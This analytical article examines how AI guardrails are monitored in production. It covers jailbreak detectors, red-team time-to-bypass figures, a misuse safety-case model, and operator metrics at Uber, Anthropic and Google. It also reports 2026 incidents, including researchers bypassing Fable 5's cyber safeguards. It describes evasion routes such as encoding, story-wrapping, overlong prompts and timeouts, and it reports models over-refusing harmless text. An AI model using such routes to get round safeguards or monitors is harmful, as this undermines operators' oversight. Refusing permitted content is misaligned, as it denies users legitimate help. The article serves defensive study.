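Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreak prompts, made with ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. Processing a prompt takes about 0.01 seconds, so the flag is available immediately.

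That 96.8% depends on a test set in which more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. The figures imply that AdaptiveGuard also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, a million requests would produce about 36,000 flags, fewer than 3% of them for jailbreaks. A sudden jump in the number of flags would still be worth investigating.

The attacks were also more familiar to AdaptiveGuard than the method's name suggests, because it had been trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary text. Its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, to match what Transurban's customers type, whereas many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long story or set of instructions. Length may therefore explain part of the result, and it would no longer help in a system that adds retrieved documents to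 every question. AdaptiveGuard would also probably not flag a harmful request in plain, familiar language, even though Llama Guard missed 28 of the 100 plain prompts.

AdaptiveGuard also learns from what it flags by adjusting a small set of added weights after each prompt. On a new type of attack, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. It took longer to adapt to attacks that used Base64 encoding or translation into Zulu. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts, which combines the share of unsafe prompts it flags with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, stayed at about 85%.

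In that experiment, every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak that AdaptiveGuard had correctly flagged. On live traffic, most flagged prompts would be harmless, and a guardrail that learned to treat them all as attacks would start blocking ordinary customers. Someone therefore has to label the flagged prompts before the guardrail learns from them, which makes updates much slower.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a more cautious way to update a guardrail in production. In each round, the operator trains a new model on the data kept from all rounds so far, then tests it on the new kind of attack and on held-out examples of every earlier kind before deciding whether to deploy it. If a round goes badly, the operator can discard it and keep the previous version.

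## Repeated attack tests and the estimate of current risk

A developer can retrain a guardrail on a new kind of attack only after someone has found it. Red teams, which are people or programs that try to defeat a system's protections, search for such attacks so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they exploit.

Red teams also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a mitigation, which ordinary traffic doesn't show. If nobody tried hard to get past a guardrail this week, the logs look the same whether a determined attacker would need ten minutes or a month. Seeded tests don't measure this either, because they use only attacks the operator already has.

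### Effort in hours and dollars

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads its red team, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently enough for a harmful project that needs many requests. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same trend as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The red team still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

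The time needed to break the safeguards also depends on the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole system would be misleading. More capable models were not much harder to break, and he credits the gains to engineering work on the safeguards. More recently, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

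FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures attackers' effort in money. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, all built from publicly documented methods, against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

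| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

No success in 1,000 random attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same way would work. This result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack, and FAR.AI itself calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Fable 5's safeguards have been bypassed outside this test, as the section on incidents describes.

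Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting bypasses, can provide a similar estimate in dollars of what it takes to find one. If nobody claims a $20,000 bounty, finding a bypass may cost more than that, but someone may also have found one and kept it or sold it elsewhere. Neither hours nor dollars measure how much harm a bypass makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first common method for rating the severity of bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

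### From red-team hours to expected harm

Seven hours may be enough to put off a curious user, but not someone who is prepared to work on an attack for months. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could convert such hours into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant and has seven steps:

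1. The developer sets a threshold *T*, the most expected harm per year that the assistant may add through one kind of misuse. The unit could be deaths or financial damage.
2. Experts describe the attacker. In the example, this is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.
3. The experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what this person would need to ask.
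4. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).
5. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards, then combines the plots into one curve.
6. An "uplift model" combines this curve with expert estimates to give the harm that the assistant adds.
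7. The developer releases the assistant only if the result is below *T*, and keeps testing after release. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The hypothetical developer also bans accounts and, every 24 hours, retrains the safeguards on newly discovered bypasses. A banned tester would stop producing results, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new one. A tester with a working bypass could also get through the entire list of requests in an afternoon, before the next daily retraining. The experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer retrains after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

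The uplift model calculates the expected harm per year as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage per success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently a misprint.)

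The red-team curve enters through *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unrestricted}}(r/Q)$$

In this model, safeguards only delay attackers. They prevent harm because some people give up before they succeed.

### An example with numbers

The paper specifies three useful requests a day and a minimum of two weeks, but gives no figures for the experts' estimates. The numbers of attempts and chances of success below are invented, but the time to find a bypass, 7 hours, is the one Davies reported.

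Suppose the attacker works eight hours a day and the developer closes each bypass after three requests. The attacker then spends another seven hours finding a new bypass for each day's worth of answers. An attempt that would take 60 working days and 180 requests with an unrestricted assistant would therefore take 112.5 working days.

Suppose also that ten people a year make an attempt, and half give up after 60 working days and half after 120. With an unrestricted assistant, their chances of success are 1% and 4% respectively. Without any assistant, their chances are a tenth of that. With safeguards, 60 days of work gets them as far as 32 days with an unrestricted assistant, and 120 days as far as 64. If the chance of success grows with the square of the time, the safeguards reduce it to 0.28% for the first group and 1.14% for the second.

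| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.025 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Safeguards, each bypass lasts for three requests | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Safeguards, one bypass keeps working | 0.246 | 0.221 |

If *T* is equivalent to 0.1 added successes a year, the third situation is acceptable and the fourth is not. The safeguards take 7 hours to defeat in both, but in the fourth the attacker spends those hours only once, so the safeguards provide almost no protection. The time needed to find a bypass is therefore of little use for estimating risk unless the developer also knows how long the bypass keeps working.

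### Why a month might be enough

Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. In the numerical example above, someone who has worked for 60 days against the safeguards is as far along as an unrestricted attacker after 32 days. Once the safeguards fail, this person needs another 28 working days, more than five weeks, to get as far as an unrestricted attacker would in 60.

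The developer therefore has to show that risk will stay below *T* for the coming month even if the safeguards fail today. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has at most two months to notice it. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months depend on example settings that the paper does not include. A real developer would have to calculate both for its own system.

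### Where the estimate could be too low

The red team has to be at least as good at evading safeguards as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would hire skilled contractors, pay them bonuses for success and give them no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. Each tester should easily outperform a novice, but novices can use bypasses that others have found, and far more people search for them after release than before. If finding a bypass takes 1,000 hours of searching on average, ten full-time testers need about two and a half weeks, while 10,000 users who each search for an hour a week need less than a day.

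Testers may search the internet for bypasses and buy them on black markets, as a novice could, but it is uncertain whether they keep up with new ones. The AI Security Institute reports that its joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Outside specialists can therefore find weaknesses in safeguards that companies have already built and tested.

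The expert estimates are harder to check, because the harm is rare or has never happened. Errors in them also compound. If the experts underestimate both the number of attempts and the damage per success by a factor of three, the estimated risk is one ninth of the true risk. The simulation also holds the number of attempts constant after a jailbreak appears. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes a similar model for cyberattacks, objects that attacks could multiply if they prove profitable, though defenders would also respond to their losses. In the fourth row of the table, increasing the attempts from ten to 30 a year would raise the added successes from 0.22 to 0.71.

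Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious values but warn that an overly cautious estimate would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The developer also has to notice new bypasses. In the example, the daily retraining uses only bypasses that the output classifier has caught or that someone has published or submitted for a bounty, so it misses any bypass that fools the classifier and stays private. Unless the red team also finds that bypass, the developer keeps reporting the third row of the table when the fourth is true, and the real uplift is almost five times the estimate.

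Developers can fix a weakness quickly once they know about it. US government testers found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But the testers' attacks relied partly on conventional software flaws, which are usually easier to fix than a classifier that fails to recognise a disguised request.

For some harms, even a day may be too long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a lasting bypass could fit more than 40 such runs into the one-month period. None of them would count in the uplift model, where any attempt shorter than two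 weeks is assumed to fail.

That comparison probably overstates the danger. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Classifiers would also have many chances to interrupt a run that processes 73 million tokens if safeguards were on. But Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly, and they leave such cases open.

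### In what sense the estimate is continuous

Clymer and colleagues say their procedure provides "a continuous signal of risk". The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the signal could come from red-teaming that continues after release or from a permanent bounty programme. Each time a tester gets another request answered, the developer can update the curve and recalculate the risk.

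The other inputs change much less often. The developer tests how long it takes to replace a banned account only once for a given identity check. The estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence stay the same until someone asks the experts again. None of the inputs counts what attackers did today, so the estimate would not change if twice as many people started an attempt. The estimate is continuous only in the sense that the developer keeps running tests and putting the results into a model.

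How current the risk estimate is depends on how often the red team succeeds. If a bypass takes 7 hours, one full-time tester produces five or six results a week. If it takes 1,000 hours, ten testers produce about one every two and a half weeks, and the developer has to extrapolate in between. The estimate for a strong safeguard is therefore based on fewer and older results than for a weak one.

If the time to find a bypass falls from 7 hours to 4, the safeguard may have weakened or the testers may have improved. Seeded tests with old attacks would help determine which.

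### Sending the same requests every two weeks

Outsiders can run fixed tests on a company's live system without access to its logs. Dai, Lurie and colleagues did this with harmless text instead of attacks in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, saved a fixed version of each page, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text. They set up their system to send the whole collection to the models every two weeks. Each week, they also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful content.

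Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. Most of the endpoint's flags were for violence, including one for a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

The averages hid sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while neither GPT-5 nor the endpoint became stricter on Israel. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% when it began to refuse two pages, one on the history of abortion and one on medical abortion. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30% about a week later.

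Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so Dai and colleagues sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Result in the regular test | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

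The repeated tests support the conclusion that GPT-4.1 had become stricter about abortion. They also show that a single request is unreliable, since a page that the model refuses 75% of the time will look acceptable in one test out of four. A change on one or two pages may be chance. Dai and colleagues do not know why refusals increased. A Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news at the time, but they note that other system updates or randomness could also explain the changes.

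Even identifying refusals took work. Switching to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list of phrases to search for, and an operator who scores seeded tests by searching for known refusal phrases would have the same problem after every model update. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. The refusal rates exclude cases where a model appeared to comply but left out parts of the text or substituted other text.

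One round of requests took about ten days. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating the requests to measure random variation could multiply that cost by a hundred. Repeating requests only for pages whose result has changed, as they did for abortion, is much cheaper, but it would not have revealed the 75% refusal rate on a page that had always passed.

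This is one of the audits Faulkner and colleagues had in mind when they objected to relying on researchers' own prompts. Because the pages are harmless, the audit can detect only false blocks, so a guardrail that had stopped working altogether would get a perfect score, a false-block rate of 0%.

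## Production systems: what operators measure and what stands in the way

Outside auditors can test a deployed system only with their own requests. The company that runs the system also has the real traffic and the guardrail's verdicts, so in principle it can measure misses as well as false blocks. A few companies have published such figures, usually without enough detail for others to check them.

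### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* describes how the ride-hailing company Uber keeps its customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. The guardrail checks each message before the agent receives it and each final answer before the customer sees it. Both checks use the same open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model takes in the text and a description of what that agent may and may not do, then outputs "allow" or "block". If a customer asks a ride-booking agent for medical advice, for example, the model can block the request even though it is harmless. Nothing inspects the agent's tool calls between the two checks.

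The guardrail's accuracy depends mostly on its list of permitted requests. Uber tested several versions on 2,000 labelled messages. Given only a general description of the agent, the model let through 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked, compared with 4.7% when given a refined list of permitted requests. It wrongly blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages in both cases. Given only a list of forbidden requests, it caught just 14.5% of out-of-scope messages, because no such list can cover everything outside an agent's purpose.

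Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to the guardrail model to finish within 100 milliseconds. That ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending each request to an outside server took too long. Uber also gave up some accuracy to meet the limit. The model it chose had a median response time of 95 milliseconds and wrongly approved 15% of a set of attacks. A more capable open model wrongly approved 7%, but its median response time was 150 milliseconds and it blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

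In a separate load test on a single processor, the chosen model took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call, and nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. At about 30 requests a second or more, the slowest 1% of calls took more than 100 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays, and every exchange needs two checks.

### How Uber measures its errors

In production, Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate, its term for the miss rate, below 2%.

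To label real traffic, Uber has a stronger model classify each interaction as allowed or not, given the agent's permitted scope but not the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then settle the cases where the guardrail and the stronger model disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because the procedure would otherwise miss any mistake that both make.

But both models work from the same description of the agent. If that description permits something harmful, both will probably allow it, and a reviewer who applies the same description will agree with them. The error rates therefore measure departures from Uber's policy, not necessarily harm to customers.

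*Persona Guardrail* gives no sample size, time period or breakdown by agent for the production rates, and no figure for how long labelling takes. To support a miss rate "below 2%" with 95% confidence, Uber would need at least 150 labelled interactions that the guardrail should have blocked, with no misses among them.

It is also unclear what Uber divides the misses by. In its offline tests, it divides them by the number of messages that the guardrail should have blocked. If the production rate uses all traffic instead, and 1% of requests ought to be blocked, a guardrail that blocked nothing would have a false-allow rate of 1% and meet the "below 2%" claim. If the production rate uses the same denominator as the tests, it is surprisingly low, given that the deployed model wrongly approved 5% of out-of-scope requests and 15% of attacks in the comparison of models. Uber may have improved the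 lists since then, or real customers may send easier requests.

If Uber keeps the same method, it can use these rates to see whether the guardrail is getting better or worse. They are poorly suited to comparisons with another company, which will have its own policy, sample and definition of an error. Outsiders can't check them without access to the labelled cases.

### Updating a policy in production

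Uber improves the guardrail mainly by editing the lists of permitted and forbidden requests, and seldom by retraining the model. Each edit goes through these steps:

1. An engineer copies the active policy and edits the copy, so the version in use does not change.
2. Uber tests the copy on clear-cut cases, on known attacks and on a sample of live traffic. The examples that prompted the edit do not count towards this test, and near-duplicates of them do not either.
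3. A person reviews the results.
4. The new policy runs in shadow mode on a sample of real requests, without affecting what users see.
5. The policy takes effect for a limited part of the traffic, and then for all of it. If something goes wrong, Uber keeps or restores the old version.

Uber's main lesson is that guardrails need continuous maintenance. The company also found it essential to distribute policies as configuration files, separately from the software that runs the model, so that it can change one agent's rules without redeploying the system that all its agents share.

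### Anthropic's month in shadow mode

Anthropic has used shadow mode to test a whole guardrail on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An activation probe reads the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

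From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the total number of requests or how many of the flagged ones were harmful.

Even without labels, the 0.05% flag rate sets an upper limit on false alarms. If the system flags 500 requests in a million, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 500. But the flag rate doesn't measure misses, so Cunningham and colleagues rely on red-teaming for evidence on detection. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

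The improvement over Anthropic's earlier system is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The older figure is the increase in refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. A conversation can contain many requests, so it has more chances to trigger the classifier than a single request does. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that, but slightly more than two intermediate designs, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%.

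Shadow mode also can't show how people react to being blocked. Someone whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it several times, and an attacker may use each refusal to improve the next attempt. If every blocked user tried twice more and was blocked both times, the number of flags would triple once the guardrail took effect.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also uses activation probes in versions of Gemini that are open to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper reports error rates from offline test sets, but not how the deployed probes perform on live traffic.

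Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts and labelled them, along with a set of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. For ordinary harmless requests, Google used prompts from its own services, with personal data removed, and counted them all as harmless. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests made these errors:

| Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|
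| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% wrongly flagged |
| Short attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% missed |

At a false-flag rate of 0.7%, the probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary requests. If 100 short attacks were mixed in with those million requests, the probe would catch about 91 of them, and nearly 99% of its flags would be wrong. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend asking a language model when the probe is uncertain. In their tests, consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

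The probe's threshold depends on how Google weighs different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-flag rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate and 25 times as heavily as the false-flag rate on harmless security questions. An operator who cared more about misses would choose a lower threshold and get different error rates from the same probe.

The evidence from the three companies differs in kind:

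| Source | Data | Who labelled it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | Production interactions, number not given | A stronger model, then reviewers | Not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, number not given | Nobody | None for counting flags |
| Kramár and colleagues | Offline test sets, partly taken from user traffic | Security experts for short attacks and similar harmless questions | Does not apply |

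Only Uber gives a miss rate for live traffic, and it is the figure with the least information about its sample.

### Before, during or after the answer

A check that runs after the answer has appeared doesn't keep the user waiting, so it can use a slower, more accurate model. But by then the operator can only limit the damage, for instance by suspending the account or fixing the guardrail.

Many systems check the answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's classifier can stop an answer partway through, although the user may already have read the beginning. Uber could keep the fast model in the request path and run the slower, more accurate one afterwards on a sample. That would show how many attacks Uber misses because of its latency limit, at least among those the slower model catches.

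With probes, this continuous checking adds little delay. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reports in its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) that its own probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5% on its Ling-3.0-flash model. That adds less than 50 milliseconds to an answer that takes ten seconds to write. When the probe also scored the prompt, the first token arrived 0.86% to 2.25% later on average. The largest of these increases was smaller than the variation between test rounds, so it may be partly noise.

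Ant Group tested up to 32 simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A busy production system might behave differently. Because a probe is tied to a particular model, Ant Group trained separate versions for 29 models.

Operators can afford a second classifier if it processes only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic's combined system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the company's last-generation classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

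This design adds a place where the guardrail can fail. If a model update lowers the probe's scores, fewer exchanges reach the second classifier, and it can't flag the ones it doesn't receive. The operator should therefore track the escalation rate as well as the final flag rate. At Anthropic's rates, 100,000 exchanges would produce about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags. A 10% fall in both would mean 550 fewer escalations, far more than chance would explain, but only five fewer flags, which could easily be chance.

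### Logs and missing requests

An operator who sees the block rate change needs to know what else changed at the same time. For every interaction, Uber records the guardrail's decision, the agent, whether the check was on the input or the output, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome. The final outcome matters because a system can fail to act on a correct decision, as in the NeMo case.

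An operator who uses probes or other scored classifiers should also log the model version, the threshold and the score. These records help separate the effects of a model update from those of a policy change made a day later. The operator can also use the scores to work out, without storing any text, how many past requests a different threshold would have blocked.

Logs and policies need protection too. When Uber tested its guardrail against automated attackers, access to the exact list of permitted requests helped the attackers most. Even when the most capable attacking model had this list, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of its attacks. These tests may understate the danger, because the attacking models often refused to write attacks.

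The operator also has to account for every request. Suppose an application receives a million requests, and the guardrail's log shows 975,000 allowed, 3,000 blocked, 21,000 rejected as too long and 500 timeouts. That leaves 500 requests with no record. They are only 0.05% of the traffic, so they would hardly affect a coverage percentage. But if all 500 came from one new version of the app, that version is probably bypassing the guardrail.

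Requests that are too long for the guardrail need their own category. Uber's guardrail accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts were longer. The system rejects these prompts before they reach the guardrail model. *Persona Guardrail* does not say whether the application then refuses the customer's request or continues without a check. If it refuses, and most of these prompts are legitimate, the length limit alone blocks requests at more than twice the reported false-block rate. If it continues, an attacker can avoid the guardrail by writing a long prompt.

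### When the guardrail does not answer in time

A time limit creates a similar choice. Suppose an application waits 100 milliseconds for a verdict and lets the request through if none arrives. In Uber's load test at 50 requests a second, slightly more than 1% of calls took longer than that and would have gone unchecked under this rule. More would go unchecked during a spike in traffic, which an attacker might be able to cause. If the application blocked these requests instead, it would turn away legitimate customers during a spike.

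The right default when a guardrail times out depends on what the system can do. For an agent that makes payments, a few minutes of refusals are usually better than an unchecked transfer. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can reasonably continue without the guardrail for a short time. Operators should count these default decisions separately from the guardrail's own, because blocking a request after a timeout is not evidence that the guardrail detected anything.

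### Setting alert thresholds

How quickly an operator notices that a guardrail has stopped flagging anything depends on the amount of traffic. A working guardrail that flags 0.05% of requests has about a 0.1% chance of flagging none in 14,000. A service with a million requests a day handles that many in 20 minutes. One with 2,000 requests a day takes a week, so it needs seeded tests to detect the failure sooner.

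This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but one persistent attacker may cause dozens in an hour, followed by a quiet day. An alert based on the number of flagged accounts would be less sensitive to such bursts. The operator can also set a separate alert for each version. A new version may handle only 5% of requests at first, so the total would barely change if that version stopped working.

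A sudden rise in flags could come from an attack, a faulty update or a news story that has many people asking about a sensitive subject. Operators can often identify the cause by reading a few dozen of the flagged requests, if they are allowed to.

### The obstacles that NIST recorded

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, collects practitioners' accounts of why monitoring is hard. It draws on three workshops the center held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

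None of the six categories is devoted to guardrails. A guardrail that misses attacks would fall under security, while one that crashes would fall under operations. A company that assigned each category to a different team could easily end up with nobody responsible for the whole path from a request to the action taken on it. Several of the obstacles in the report apply directly to guardrails.

One obstacle is the lack of ground truth, meaning data with known correct labels. Labels for live traffic often arrive late, cost too much or never exist. When Ant Group tested SingProbe on answers that its model had just written, it had no such labels, so it used the majority verdict of three other detectors instead. On the same three benchmarks, the probe's average F1 score was 0.86 on existing labelled answers but 0.65 on the new ones. Ant Group attributes the low score largely to the small number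 of unsafe answers, which makes each disagreement count heavily. But the other detectors may also have been wrong, and the score can't show whether they were.

Workshop participants also asked how to establish a baseline and how far performance can move from it before someone must act. For guardrails, seeded tests provide a safer baseline than the first weeks in production, because the guardrail may already be disconnected during those weeks.

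A third obstacle is drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's performance. One participant asked how to monitor it when operators quickly act on what they find. If Uber edits a policy each time reviewers discover a new kind of miss, a change in the block rate may come from the edits or from changes in customer behavior. One solution would be to keep the old policy running in shadow mode for a few weeks. Both versions would then run on the same requests, so a change in traffic could not explain a difference between them.

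Fragmented logs make guardrails harder to monitor. The application, the guardrail and the tools an agent uses may run on different servers and keep separate records. To find out whether a tool call ran despite being blocked, the operator has to match records from all three. A shared request number makes this possible if every component passes it on.

Privacy limits what operators can keep. Uber excludes prompts and answers from its routine metrics and stores only a sample of the text for investigation, with restricted access and a deletion date. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help identify a user even when the log contains no name.

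Some contracts forbid the provider to store any of the customer's text, which is known as zero retention and is the strictest case for monitoring. The provider can usually still count verdicts and run seeded tests with that customer's settings, but it can't label the customer's traffic later or search last week's requests for a newly discovered attack. If the contract permits, a second model such as CorrectGuard could check decisions while the text is still in memory and keep only the result. Estimating the miss rate for this traffic from customers who allow storage is risky, because a bank with a zero-retention contract probably sends very different requests than a member of the public does.

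Rao and colleagues record opinions and do not measure how common these problems are. Their counts show how often a subject came up in the workshops and papers, which depends on who attended and which papers the reviewers chose. The attendance is also uncertain, since the report gives a total of over 250 people but lists workshops of 33, 26 and 157, which add up to 216. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before Uber published its error rates and Anthropic published its shadow-mode results.

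### Reassessment under the EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which EU law treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to keep monitoring their models after release. If they have reason to believe that their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model, they must reassess the risks and mitigations and update their report to the EU's AI Office. For their most capable models, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months. The code sets no maximum miss rate for guardrails, and a report every six months would be far too infrequent to catch a disconnected one promptly, so developers still need faster checks of their own.

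## Incidents in which a guardrail failed or misfired

Faster checks might have shortened some of the guardrail incidents that became public in 2026. Three involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, and one involved Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers got past a guardrail in one case, while in the other three, guardrails blocked, weakened or rerouted requests that users considered legitimate. Neither company has described what its internal monitors showed at the time, so any claim about which monitor could have revealed a problem sooner is an inference.

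### The bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5's guardrail includes classifiers that check requests and answers and block those that could help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past these safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

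The US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier. Anthropic does not say when the Amazon researchers found the bypass or when it first heard about it.

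The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though Anthropic does not say how many tests it ran. If the classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says any information the model gives in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones.

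The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. If the false-block rate on coding requests rose by 0.1 percentage points, a million such requests would produce 1,000 more false blocks. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

It is debatable whether the bypass was a serious miss. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin, and it made this buffer much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests in this buffer or, in some cases, ambiguous ones. More serious jailbreaks unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

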